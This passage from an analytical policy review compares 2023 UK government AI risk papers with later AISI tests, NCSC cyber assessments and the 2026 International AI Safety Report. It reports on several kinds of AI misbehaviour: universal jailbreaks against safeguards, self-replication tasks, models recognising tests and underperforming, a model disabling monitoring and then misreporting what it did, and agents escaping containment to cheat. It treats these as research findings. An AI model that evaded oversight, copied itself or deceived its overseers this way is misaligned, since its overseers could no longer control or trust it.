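|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
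| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI may still have helped a little. People who had it were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people modestly or helped them substantially.

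AI helped a lot with written instructions but little with laboratory work, partly because the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the hardest planning task. Another reason is probably that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which the government had named as a barrier in Annex B. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

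The trial supports DSIT's judgement that AI had only a limited effect on biological risks, and suggests that this was still true for beginners using mid-2025 models. It cannot rule out a larger effect, since only nine people finished. It also gives little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a model's knowledge. Because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, the trial did not test whether a terrorist could get hold of one.

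AISI's other evidence is a little more worrying. AISI wrote in its trends report that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and did not say how people without AI had done. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded. Even a clear link might only mean that keener participants both asked more questions and worked harder.

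Hong and colleagues found a much smaller difference than someone would have expected from reading only DSIT's description of what models could tell people about laboratory work.

### Agents, copying and safeguards

DSIT's 2023 description of AI agents that got stuck in loops was already out of date by mid-2025, as AISI's results on hour-long software tasks showed.

DSIT was more accurate about how agents might improve. It expected gains from better scaffolds, even if the model stayed the same. AISI later found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised average success on a set of software problems by almost 40% compared with a basic one. DSIT also suggested that agents might learn to spot their own errors and break long tasks into smaller steps. Newer models do much of this by reasoning through a problem before they answer.

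The claim that no AI system could copy itself and survive on the internet without human help stayed true for longer. AISI splits this ability into tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model's chance of escaping was lower than 60%, because the tasks are simplified and a model would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four tasks, for example, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The models were also weakest at the later stages, which involve installing a copy on another computer and keeping it running. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and found no evidence that they tried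 to copy themselves without being told to. DSIT's claim was therefore probably still true at the end of 2025, though by a much smaller margin than in 2023.

DSIT's warning that safeguards were not robust has held up best of the main paper's claims about existing models. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards for many different requests, in every system it had tested. Some companies had made such jailbreaks much harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards on requests related to biological weapons, and more than seven hours to get past a different model's in a test six months later. Other models and subjects had much weaker protection, so the government's remark in Annex B that safeguards varied in effectiveness was also still accurate.

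### Which scenario came closest

GO-Science did not assign probabilities to its five scenarios for 2030, so nobody can score them. Readers can still compare them with the world of late 2026 to see which is closest.

| Scenario | What fits 2026 | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| *Unpredictable advanced AI* | Agents that act alone, sudden jumps in hacking ability | The jumps came from closed models, not open-source developers |
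| *AI disrupts the workforce* | A few big companies lead | The leading models are general, not narrow |
| *AI "Wild West"* | Many capable models from several countries, some with weak safeguards | The best models are far more than "moderately capable" |
| *Advanced AI on a knife edge* | Closed models lead, and can plan and finish long tasks | Open models are months behind, not far behind |
| *AI disappoints* | People can still misuse AI | Progress has been fast |

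*Advanced AI on a knife edge* is the scenario that best matches what has happened. In it, a big company has a system that completes long tasks by itself, and testers worry that it behaves differently because it can detect that it is being tested. AISI has seen a mild version of this. It searched more than 2,700 test records for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, but in a few cases models detected that they were in a test and behaved differently.

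The scenario does not fully match what has happened. Its fictional company calls its system an AGI and has evidence for the claim, whereas AISI wrote in December 2025 only that AGI was plausible in the coming years. GO-Science also imagined that open-source developers would be "nowhere near" the leading companies. They are actually only a few months behind, which adds some of the danger described in another scenario, *Unpredictable advanced AI*.

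GO-Science correctly predicted that the leading companies would stay ahead, but not who their closest competitors would be. It had singled out Meta as a competitor, but the two models that AISI tested in 2026 as candidates for the leading open model, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, came from China. Only GO-Science's *AI "Wild West"* scenario described authoritarian states releasing some of the most advanced models, and it focused more on states than on companies.

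Timing was a bigger problem. In GO-Science's most advanced scenarios, the breakthrough comes in the late 2020s, so a policymaker who used them to plan for 2030 would have faced some of the same problems four years early. *AI disappoints*, the scenario that members of the public had liked best, is the furthest from what happened. In it, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030.

### Which evidence lasted best

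The claims that DSIT based on published research held up best, provided they described a trend or a weakness. Research on how models improve with more computing power and data supported DSIT's correct forecast that rapid progress would continue. Research on jailbreaks identified a problem that companies have since reduced but not solved. DSIT also used research to describe what the models of 2023 could not do, and these descriptions were accurate but soon out of date. They usually included the word "current" or "today's", so quoting them now as claims about AI in general misrepresents them.

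The experts correctly expected companies to stay ahead of open-source models, mainly because of the cost of computing power. GO-Science added that cheaper methods might change this, and the gap did narrow. The experts' dates for AGI have been of little use. The earliest, 2025, was too soon, and no future event could contradict the range because it includes "never".

The intelligence judgements are much harder to assess. All three forecasts with a good Brier score are about technology, where secret information was probably little help. Secret information might have helped most with the forecasts about criminals and terrorists, but the public still has no reliable way to tell whether those were right. The government could change this for crime, without revealing sources, by publishing how many fraud and ransomware cases the police had linked to AI in each year since 2023.

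## Later British assessments built on classified or confidential evidence

The closest successors to Annex B are the NCSC's public assessments of how AI affects cyberattacks. The NCSC can draw on secret intelligence, but it publishes its assessments under its own name, whereas Annex B is unsigned. AISI relies on its own tests of companies' models, another kind of evidence that outsiders rarely see.

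### The NCSC assessments of 2024 and 2025

On 24 January 2024, three months after Annex B came out, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which names NCSC Assessment as the team responsible. The same team wrote *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the NCSC published in May 2025.

| | Annex B | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | None named | NCSC Assessment | NCSC Assessment |
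| Sources listed | Research, intelligence assessments, expert insights, open sources | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material, open sources | The same four as in 2024 |
| Yardstick | Printed, but many forecasts use "could" or "can" | Printed; in six of eight key judgements | Printed; in all six key judgements |
| Threat actors | Criminals, terrorists, activists, individuals | A table of three groups, including states | States, criminals and others, without a table |
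| Confidence ratings | None | None | None |
| Sources for each judgement | None | None | None |
| Time limit | 2025 | Two years, but also "to 2025" | 2027 |

The NCSC's list of sources describes how the team works in general, and its wording is almost the same in both assessments, so readers cannot tell which judgements depend on classified intelligence or whether that intelligence changed any of them.

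In 2025, the minister Pat McFadden launched the second assessment at an NCSC conference by saying "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. The published text therefore probably started as a classified document. The NCSC did not mention this in the text or mark any cuts, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials removed.

In 2024 the NCSC gave no probability for its forecast that the threat to 2025 would come from improvements to existing methods of attack, although it wrote that it uses the yardstick "every time" it makes a judgement or prediction. The forecast resembles Annex B's central one, that AI was "more likely" to amplify existing risks than create new ones. In 2025 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" (80–90%) that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods.

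The 2024 assessment also covered foreign states, whose omission was the biggest gap in Annex B. It sorted attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each with five activities. On the NCSC's scale for this help, "uplift" without a qualifier ranks between "moderate" and "significant" uplift.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Less skilled hackers, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
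|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

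This is more useful than a general statement that AI could help attackers. A company can see, for example, that it should expect more convincing phishing emails from amateurs, but AI probably won't help those amateurs move around its network. The phrase "from a low base" also matters, because a beginner who improves a lot may still be less dangerous than a state that improves a little.

One cell in the table gives a probability where the others give an amount, so readers learn that AI may help highly capable states with malware, but not by how much. The NCSC also wrote in paragraph 6 that any help with malware would "highly likely" be limited to attackers who were already capable, but its table shows AI helping the least skilled group with malware more than it helps organised criminals. The paragraph may be about advanced malware while the table includes simple kinds, but the NCSC did not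 explain the discrepancy.

The NCSC left the table out of its 2025 assessment. That assessment still distinguishes highly capable states from groups that would mostly adapt commercial or open-source models, but it no longer compares how much AI would help each type of actor with each activity. Neither assessment names a country.

In 2024, the NCSC also improved on Annex B by stating an important assumption, that there would be no major breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as AGI. It said this assumption needed regular review. Readers therefore know to stop relying on the forecasts if such a breakthrough happens. In 2025, the NCSC wrote instead that "technical surprise is likely". It did not define a surprise, so this forecast is almost as hard to test as Annex B's prediction of unanticipated threats.

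The 2025 assessment repeats one of Annex B's forecasts with a later date. The government had called full automation of hacking "unlikely" by 2025, and the NCSC called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". The NCSC then said that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", which treats as certain something it had just given a 25–35% chance of being wrong. By December 2026 the forecast looked much less likely to hold, after two models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which nobody was defending, without human help.

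These assessments replace only part of Annex B. The NCSC limited the second one to cyber intrusion and excluded influence operations, such as propaganda campaigns. Neither assessment covers child sexual abuse images or terrorists' use of AI to develop weapons, so neither shows whether the government has changed its mind about those risks since 2023.

### Forecasts to 2028

The newest assessment in the series, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028. It lists the same four kinds of source.

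The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had already made one judgement about 2028 public in a lecture in June. He cited the NCSC's "latest assessment" that attackers were highly likely to use AI against known flaws in old technology in critical infrastructure. The NCSC had not yet published the November text, so his listeners had to take this conclusion on trust, as readers of Annex B had.

The stated probability also changed as others repeated it. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* and The Record both kept Horne's "highly likely". But RUSI, which had hosted the lecture, wrote in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that attackers "will likely" do this. On the yardstick, that lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. RUSI is a defence think tank, but like the BBC and The Independent in 2023, it did not treat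 "likely" as a technical term.

The NCSC was more specific about states in its 2026 annual review. It judged China, Russia and other states highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thought it highly likely that China intended to do so. It also described an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. Annex B has nothing comparable, though it seems the government can publish such details when it wants to.

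According to the review, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. These figures provide a baseline for the NCSC's general warnings. But none of the counts that Constantin reports separates attacks that used AI from other attacks, so they cannot show how much difference AI has made.

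ABC News may have misreported one of the NCSC's findings. According to its article *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the NCSC thought attackers were more likely to use AI to extend existing methods than to find "brand new vulnerabilities". But in 2025 the NCSC had expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. The NCSC may have changed its mind, but the reporter more likely confused new kinds of attack with new software flaws. The same article mentions that AI had helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on.

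The NCSC wrote in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, that AI was "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". As a formal probability term, "unlikely" would mean a chance of about one in three or four that AI will fundamentally change what spies and criminals want. The NCSC probably meant the word in its everyday sense, as GO-Science probably did with "highly unlikely" in Annex A.

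A forecast to 2028 may need revising long before then. In December 2026, when the NCSC's latest assessment was about a month old, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

### How AISI's results reach the public

In 2023, DSIT relied on OpenAI for GPT-4's exam results, but AISI now measures models itself. Its trends report explains enough of the process for readers to trace a result from the company to the public.

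A developer gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to a model through an API, which lets AISI's software send the model questions and receive its answers. AISI sometimes gets this access before the model's release, or tests a version with different safeguards from the public one. Such testing can give officials early warning of a danger, but the results may not describe the product people end up using. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models, so it may miss abilities that further training would bring out.

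AISI depends on companies' cooperation. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A company that disliked AISI's results might offer less access next time. Readers of the trends report could not easily notice this, or even a company's absence, because AISI did not name the models or companies in its results.

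The test depends on the subject. To find out whether a model can write instructions for a laboratory experiment, AISI gives it a long writing task and has AI graders score the answer from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the instructions lack something essential. To check the scores, AISI had people try some of the instructions in a real laboratory. For other subjects, it uses questions that software can mark, simulated computer networks, experts who try to get past safeguards, and trials that compare people with and without AI.

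AISI usually runs each task ten times per model and calculates a success rate for each task. It then averages these rates and estimates how far the average might differ from the model's true average on tasks of that kind. This estimate, the standard error, is the standard deviation of the task rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

If a model's success rates on 11 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its average is 0.3 ÷ √11, or about 0.09. If the measured average is 60%, the true average could easily be 51% or 69%. Running each task a hundred times would help little, because the main uncertainty comes from having only 11 tasks. Annex B and the NCSC assessments lack this kind of information about reliability. However, a standard error covers only statistical error and cannot show whether the tasks resemble anything an attacker would do.

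AISI then decides how to present the results. Many of its charts show the best score any model had achieved by each date. The lines on these charts can never fall, even if most new models are worse than the old ones. This is a sensible way to show what the best AI can do, but it does not reliably show how a typical model performs.

AISI also reports some scores relative to those of human experts, and readers can mistake these relative differences for percentage points. It wrote that models beat its experts on open-ended biology questions by up to 60%. The experts scored 38%, so the top model score was about 61% (38 × 1.6), not 98%.

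AISI removes sensitive details from what it publishes. It withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and combined its results to show trends instead of ranking companies. It published the first trends report in December 2025, after two years of testing, so officials may have seen individual results long before the public saw anonymised ones.

AISI has since become more open in some of its work. In 2026, it named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in its study of open models, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in its account of the simulated network. Readers can look up those models' release dates, prices and results on other people's tests, which they couldn't do for the unnamed models in the trends report.

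### What outsiders can repeat

How much outsiders can check varies from one part of the trends report to another.

| Subject | What is public |
|---|---|
| Software problems | The benchmark, SWE-bench, so others can run it themselves |
| Copying itself to other computers | A paper on AISI's 20 tests, of which the trends report used 11 |
| Hacking | AISI's framework for building and running tests |
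| Political persuasion | A paper in the journal *Science* |
| Biology and chemistry questions | A description of the method, but not the questions |
| Safeguards of two leading models | The time experts needed to get past them, but not the models' names |

Outsiders can't repeat AISI's biology test because they don't have the questions. Even if they wrote similar ones, they wouldn't know which models to run them on for a comparison with AISI's results.

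There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Detailed tests of dangerous biology could help people who want to cause harm. Private questions are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, which was one of GO-Science's worries about companies' tests in Annex A. A private test can therefore be more accurate than a public one, but readers have to trust whoever ran it.

It is less clear why AISI needed to hide the names of models that anyone could already buy or download. Companies may have insisted on it as a condition of access, or AISI may have wanted to avoid publishing a ranking. Publishing the names would have let other researchers test the same models with their own questions. Such tests can be useful. Irregular's separate tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, found limits that AISI's undefended network could not reveal.

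AISI could ask an independent group with security clearance to repeat a random sample of the secret tests. The group could publish how closely its scores matched AISI's without revealing any questions.

AISI's results are still a big improvement on the companies' own tests that DSIT cited. AISI doesn't sell models, can run the same test on several companies' products, and published its main limitations. But it isn't free of outside pressures, because it belongs to a government that wants to attract AI companies and to be known for its work on AI safety.

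The two kinds of restricted evidence may now overlap. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a blog post that AISI wrote with the NCSC. The NCSC's analysts could easily use AISI's results, but they do not list government tests among their four kinds of source. If an NCSC forecast matches an AISI test result, readers cannot assume that the two bodies reached it independently.

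### Was the UK first?

In February 2024, the UK government claimed to have been the first to "formally publish our assessment" of advanced AI. This went further than Donelan's statement in October 2023 that the UK was the first country to "formally summarise the risks". The word "our" presents the assessment as the government's own view. That fits Annex B better than the main paper, which carries a disclaimer about government policy.

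Other official bodies had published assessments of the same technology months earlier. In March 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, published a report on how criminals might use ChatGPT and similar models for fraud, disinformation and cybercrime. In May, Germany's federal cyber security agency, the BSI, published a paper on the opportunities and risks of large language models. In June, the Australian government released a report on generative AI, dated March, that it had commissioned from academics.

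None of these covers as much as the British papers. The government's claim is therefore defensible if it means that no other government had published such a broad official assessment, but wrong if it means that no official body had assessed the risks of leading models. The words "formally" and "advanced" are vague enough to allow either reading. It would have been more accurate to say that the UK published an unusually broad assessment early.

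### How much the 2023 papers influenced later work

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 NCSC assessment cites the 2023 papers, and the papers' early date does not show that they influenced anyone. The 2024 assessment begins with a comment on government policy that mentions the Bletchley summit and its declaration, but not the papers written for the summit. The 2025 assessment names only the 2024 assessment as its predecessor.

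The best evidence of a link is in the 2025 glossary, where the NCSC defined frontier AI as systems whose tasks "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced systems". DSIT had used the same words in the main paper, except that it wrote "models" instead of "systems". The NCSC must have taken the definition from the main paper or from another document that had copied it. The shared definition does not show that the NCSC and DSIT used the same method or reached the same conclusions.

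A simpler explanation for the NCSC's methods is that it already knew how to publish judgements based partly on secret material. British analysts had used a probability yardstick since the early 2000s. In April 2023, six months before Annex B, the NCSC published *The threat from commercial cyber proliferation*, an assessment of the trade in hacking tools that also used the yardstick.

The NCSC may even have influenced Annex B. NCSC officials contributed to Annex A, and NCSC analysts may have supplied some of the intelligence assessments behind Annex B. Annex B and the 2024 assessment both use "to 2025" alongside a limit of 18 months, and both predict that AI will lower the barrier for unskilled attackers. Nobody outside government can tell whether these similarities arose because the NCSC borrowed from Annex B, because Annex B borrowed from the NCSC, or because both used an earlier secret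 assessment.

The papers are more closely connected to AISI. In the main paper, DSIT complained that safety testing was ad hoc and had no established standards, and AISI's work addresses both problems. But Sunak announced the institute in the same speech that launched the papers, so their publication cannot have led to the decision. The government had probably already decided that it needed to test models itself, and the papers made its reasons public.

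## What the International AI Safety Report kept and changed

In the speech that launched the papers, Sunak proposed a global panel of experts, nominated by the governments at the summit, to publish a report on the state of AI science. The governments agreed to support such a report, and Yoshua Bengio, who had reviewed the main paper, became its chair. The series is now called the International AI Safety Report.

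| Edition | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Summit in Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | Summit in Paris the next month |
| First key update | October 2025 | Capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Summit in India |

The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Independent experts wrote it and had full control over its content, while officials helped to run the secretariat. In 2023, officials had written the main paper and outside experts had commented on it.

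The British government still publishes the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition has a DSIT research series number, the Crown owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at AISI, which is part of DSIT. Readers therefore have to take the writers' independence partly on trust. But the edition names 33 writers besides Bengio, and any of them could object publicly if officials interfered.

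### The two documents compared

| | Main paper (2023) | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | None named | Bengio and 33 others |
| References | 279 footnotes | More than 1,450 references |
| Choice of sources | No explanation | A cut-off date of December 2025, but no search terms |
| Preprints | No label | No label, but references name the journal or preprint server |
| AI companies' own results | No label | An asterisk |
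| Disagreement | "Some experts", "many experts" | Similar phrases, often with several sources for each side |
| Reviewers | Eight people | Government nominees, 24 senior advisers, almost 50 organisations and many individuals |
| Gaps in the evidence | Occasional remarks | A separate heading for each risk |
| Scale for words such as "likely" | None | None |
| Secret material | One citation of Annex B | Published evidence only |
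| Recommendation | More research | No specific policies |

The most useful change is an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published, or that has more than half its authors working at one. DSIT had used OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 without such a label.

The label covers AI companies but not security companies, so the CyberArk and HYAS posts on malware that DSIT cited would not get an asterisk. It also depends on careful checking. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

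The International AI Safety Report went through a much larger review than the 2023 papers. Specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read a combined draft. Ada Lovelace Institute staff, who had criticised the summit's focus on frontier models, could comment this time. So could Meta, which had nobody on GO-Science's list of contributors.

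The writers decided which of the reviewers' comments to use. They incorporated feedback "where appropriate", and the edition does not include the comments or the writers' replies. Some reviewers also had ties to the writers. For example, Malcolm Murray, who led one chapter, works at SaferAI, which reviewed the draft.

The government nominees came from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. One was from China, whereas GO-Science had listed nobody from a Chinese institution in 2023. The United States is not among them, although American developers produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues cite. Its absence makes the edition less useful as a basis for international agreement, though it does not make the science worse.

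As with the main paper, it is not entirely clear whose views the text represents. According to a disclaimer, they are not necessarily those of Bengio, anyone else involved or any government that supported the work, although Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

In 2023, DSIT judged that AI had a limited effect on biological and chemical risks, but it cited no source and admitted that studies had not compared AI with a web search. Bengio and colleagues, who had such comparisons, concluded that AI can give people relevant knowledge, including some practical knowledge that usually comes from laboratory experience, but that the evidence of real help is "mixed".

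One new piece of evidence was a test of knowledge, not laboratory work, in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at finding faults in virology procedures.

Early studies comparing AI with internet search found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and may have used unrepresentative participants. A later Anthropic study found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

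The International AI Safety Report relied heavily on the Anthropic document that reported this result, and cited it as the only source for the claim that AI gets relevant information to novices faster than an internet search does. DSIT had similarly relied on a single report, but that report was unpublished. In 2026, readers could look up the Anthropic document, and an asterisk marked it as coming from a company.

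Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came out after the edition's cut-off date. It found no significant benefit for beginners, which is consistent with the word "mixed", and the writers could have compared it with Anthropic's smaller study.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had reached a dangerous level, but they added the safeguards because they could not rule it out. They can relax the safeguards if later tests are reassuring.

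Bengio and colleagues also explain why better evidence is slow to come. A researcher who tested whether AI helps people make a real weapon might break national law or an international treaty. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well the results apply to dangerous work.

The later writers were less certain than the government about only one part of the subject, the physical obstacles to an attack. In 2023, the government thought supply chains would almost certainly hold back sophisticated attacks. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much material barriers still constrained attackers. More research had made the answer less clear, partly because most of it tested the information AI can provide rather than attackers' ability to buy materials.

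The edition also covers more kinds of AI. DSIT had named AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 as narrow systems outside the main paper's scope, whereas the 2026 edition counts AlphaFold 3 and DALL·E 3 as general-purpose AI. This broader scope let it include new research on biological design tools. In one study, 23% of the best tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the best tools met both criteria. In another study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

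### Loss of control

DSIT had argued that an AI system would need both the disposition and the ability to reduce human control. Bengio and colleagues kept these two conditions and added a third, that people must put the system somewhere it can do serious harm. An AI system that can create new cloud servers, for example, has opportunities to do harm that a customer service chatbot lacks. The third condition is useful to governments because they can restrict a system's access even if nobody understands its goals.

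Much more evidence was available for the separate steps than in 2023.

| Step | DSIT's evidence in 2023 | Later evidence in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues unintended goals | A claw that only appeared to grasp a ball | Human feedback made AI better at convincing people it was right, but not at being right |
| AI deceives people | Lies in a simple game | Models disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done |
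| AI behaves differently in tests | None | Leading models often recognised tests, and some scored lower when told that a high score would bring restrictions |
| AI copies itself | Agents could do some of the tasks involved | One model copied files that researchers had presented as its own to new servers |
| AI carries out long plans | Agents got stuck in loops | The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019 |

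The International AI Safety Report reuses some older evidence. To show how AI can learn the wrong lesson, it describes an agent that researchers had trained to collect a coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the coin's old location. This experiment comes from a 2021 paper that DSIT had already cited.

Most of the newer results come from laboratory tests in which researchers set up the situation. The model that disabled its monitoring, for example, had been instructed to achieve its goal "at all costs". Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that such behaviour might not occur in ordinary use, and judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

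The International AI Safety Report had no better way than DSIT to estimate the likelihood of outcomes as bad as human extinction. It said that experts disagreed, and cited six works for the view that such outcomes are plausible and four for the view that they are not. This was fairer to the sceptics than DSIT's citation of a single opinion article, though ten works cannot show how opinion divides among thousands of researchers.

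Bengio spoke more strongly than the text. At its launch, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. He went much further in September 2026, saying in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies' AI agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating.

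These incidents go beyond the behaviour described in the February edition, which reported only rudimentary forms seen in laboratories. They still fall short of that edition's definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. But anyone who quotes the February edition as a description of current AI should mention what has happened since.

### The evidence dilemma

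Bengio and colleagues used the term "evidence dilemma" for having to make decisions about AI before the evidence is firm. A government that acts early may introduce rules that do not work or even cause harm, and may then find them hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that it could have prevented.

The dilemma arises because AI improves faster than researchers can study its effects. Suppose a trial takes two years from design to publication, and the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months. By the time the results come out, new models will be able to complete tasks about 11 times as long as the tested models could (2 to the power of 24/7). A minister will then have to make rules for the new models using results that are still true of the old ones.

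DSIT had seen part of this problem in 2023. It said in the conclusion of the UK government's main paper that the government was being proactive "rather than waiting for [the risks] to transpire". But the action it called for was more research, which takes time. Research makes a government less likely to introduce bad rules, but it doesn't protect anyone from harm that occurs before the results arrive.

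The 2026 International AI Safety Report described the choice between acting too soon and waiting too long more clearly than DSIT did, but it did not say how to make it. Both supporters and opponents of strict rules can quote part of it in their favor. The dilemma also seems harsher than it is if all forms of action are treated alike. A rule that makes companies report accidents is cheap and easy to repeal, and it produces evidence, so a government needs much less proof to introduce it than to ban a model.

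The edition describes one way to make the dilemma less severe. In an "if-then" commitment, a company decides in advance which safeguards it will add if a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability, so nobody has to agree now on whether the ability will appear. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically contain such commitments. The commitments work only if the tests are reliable, and tests are less reliable when models can distinguish them from ordinary use.

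The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since taken up the idea. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its press release warned that firm evidence might come too late for governments to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The warning leaves out the danger of acting too early, so what was a dilemma becomes an argument for acting soon. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so its agreement with the earlier report is not independent support.

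### Did the 2023 papers set a precedent?

The forewords and introduction to the 2026 edition credit the Bletchley summit with starting the series and quote the Bletchley Declaration to explain the choice of risks, but they do not mention the discussion papers. If the papers were cited elsewhere, among the more than 1,450 references, that would show that the writers found a particular claim useful, but not that they adopted DSIT's approach.

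The two documents do arrange the risks in a similar way.

| Main paper | 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Misuse: weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation | Malicious use: the same subjects, plus other crime |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions: loss of control and unreliable AI |
| Societal harms: false information, jobs, bias | Systemic risks: jobs and human autonomy |
| Conditions that make risks worse | Technical and institutional challenges |

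DSIT had discussed the gradual handover of decisions to AI as part of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues moved part of this subject to their section on human autonomy, where they discuss people who trust AI too readily. They also left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, and they intended the UN panel's work to cover these broader concerns. People who complained in 2023 that speculative dangers were crowding out present harms could fairly object to this choice for the same reason.

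A similar arrangement is weak evidence of influence, since many people would separate deliberate misuse from accidents. The wording is stronger evidence. DSIT's definition of an API, given in a footnote, begins with "a set of rules and protocols that enables integration and communication", and the definition in the 2026 glossary begins with the same 11 words. The glossary also defines frontier AI much as DSIT did, as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI of the day. Either these definitions came from the main paper, perhaps through an earlier edition of the report, or both documents used a common source.

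Many of the people involved in the 2023 papers also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Three of the main paper's eight reviewers returned, with Bengio as chair and Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid as senior advisers. Geoffrey Hinton, Anton Korinek and Ben Brooks, who had contributed to Annex A, helped with the 2026 edition. Daron Acemoglu, Thomas Dietterich and Stephen Casper also contributed to the report, and DSIT had cited work by each of them.

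The 2023 papers share people, definitions and a sponsoring department with the later report, but there is much less sign that they shaped its method. The later report's asterisk and regular pages on evidence gaps have no equivalent in the main 2023 paper, though GO-Science's warnings in Annex A come close. The OECD developed the four scenarios in the report's 2026 edition, which differ in how fast AI improves, whereas GO-Science had varied five things at once. Sunak proposed both the international report and AISI before the public could respond to the papers.

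### Why the report does not use intelligence

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they had drawn on evidence "published before December 2025". A disclaimer in the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise describes the text as a synthesis of existing research. Both full reports list classified information among the things that make biological and chemical risks harder to assess, which suggests the writers had no access to it. The 2026 edition describes this as a particular problem for evidence on how states use AI.

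An international panel could hardly rely on secret intelligence. Its nominees include people from China, Ukraine, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Britain would not show all of them what its agencies know about hostile states. Most of the writers work at universities, research groups and charities, and few are likely to have security clearance. If Britain gave secret material only to the writers it trusted, the others would have to put their names to claims they could not check. They might also suspect that Britain had shared only the intelligence that suited its policy, and after the Iraq war Britain would struggle to persuade them otherwise.

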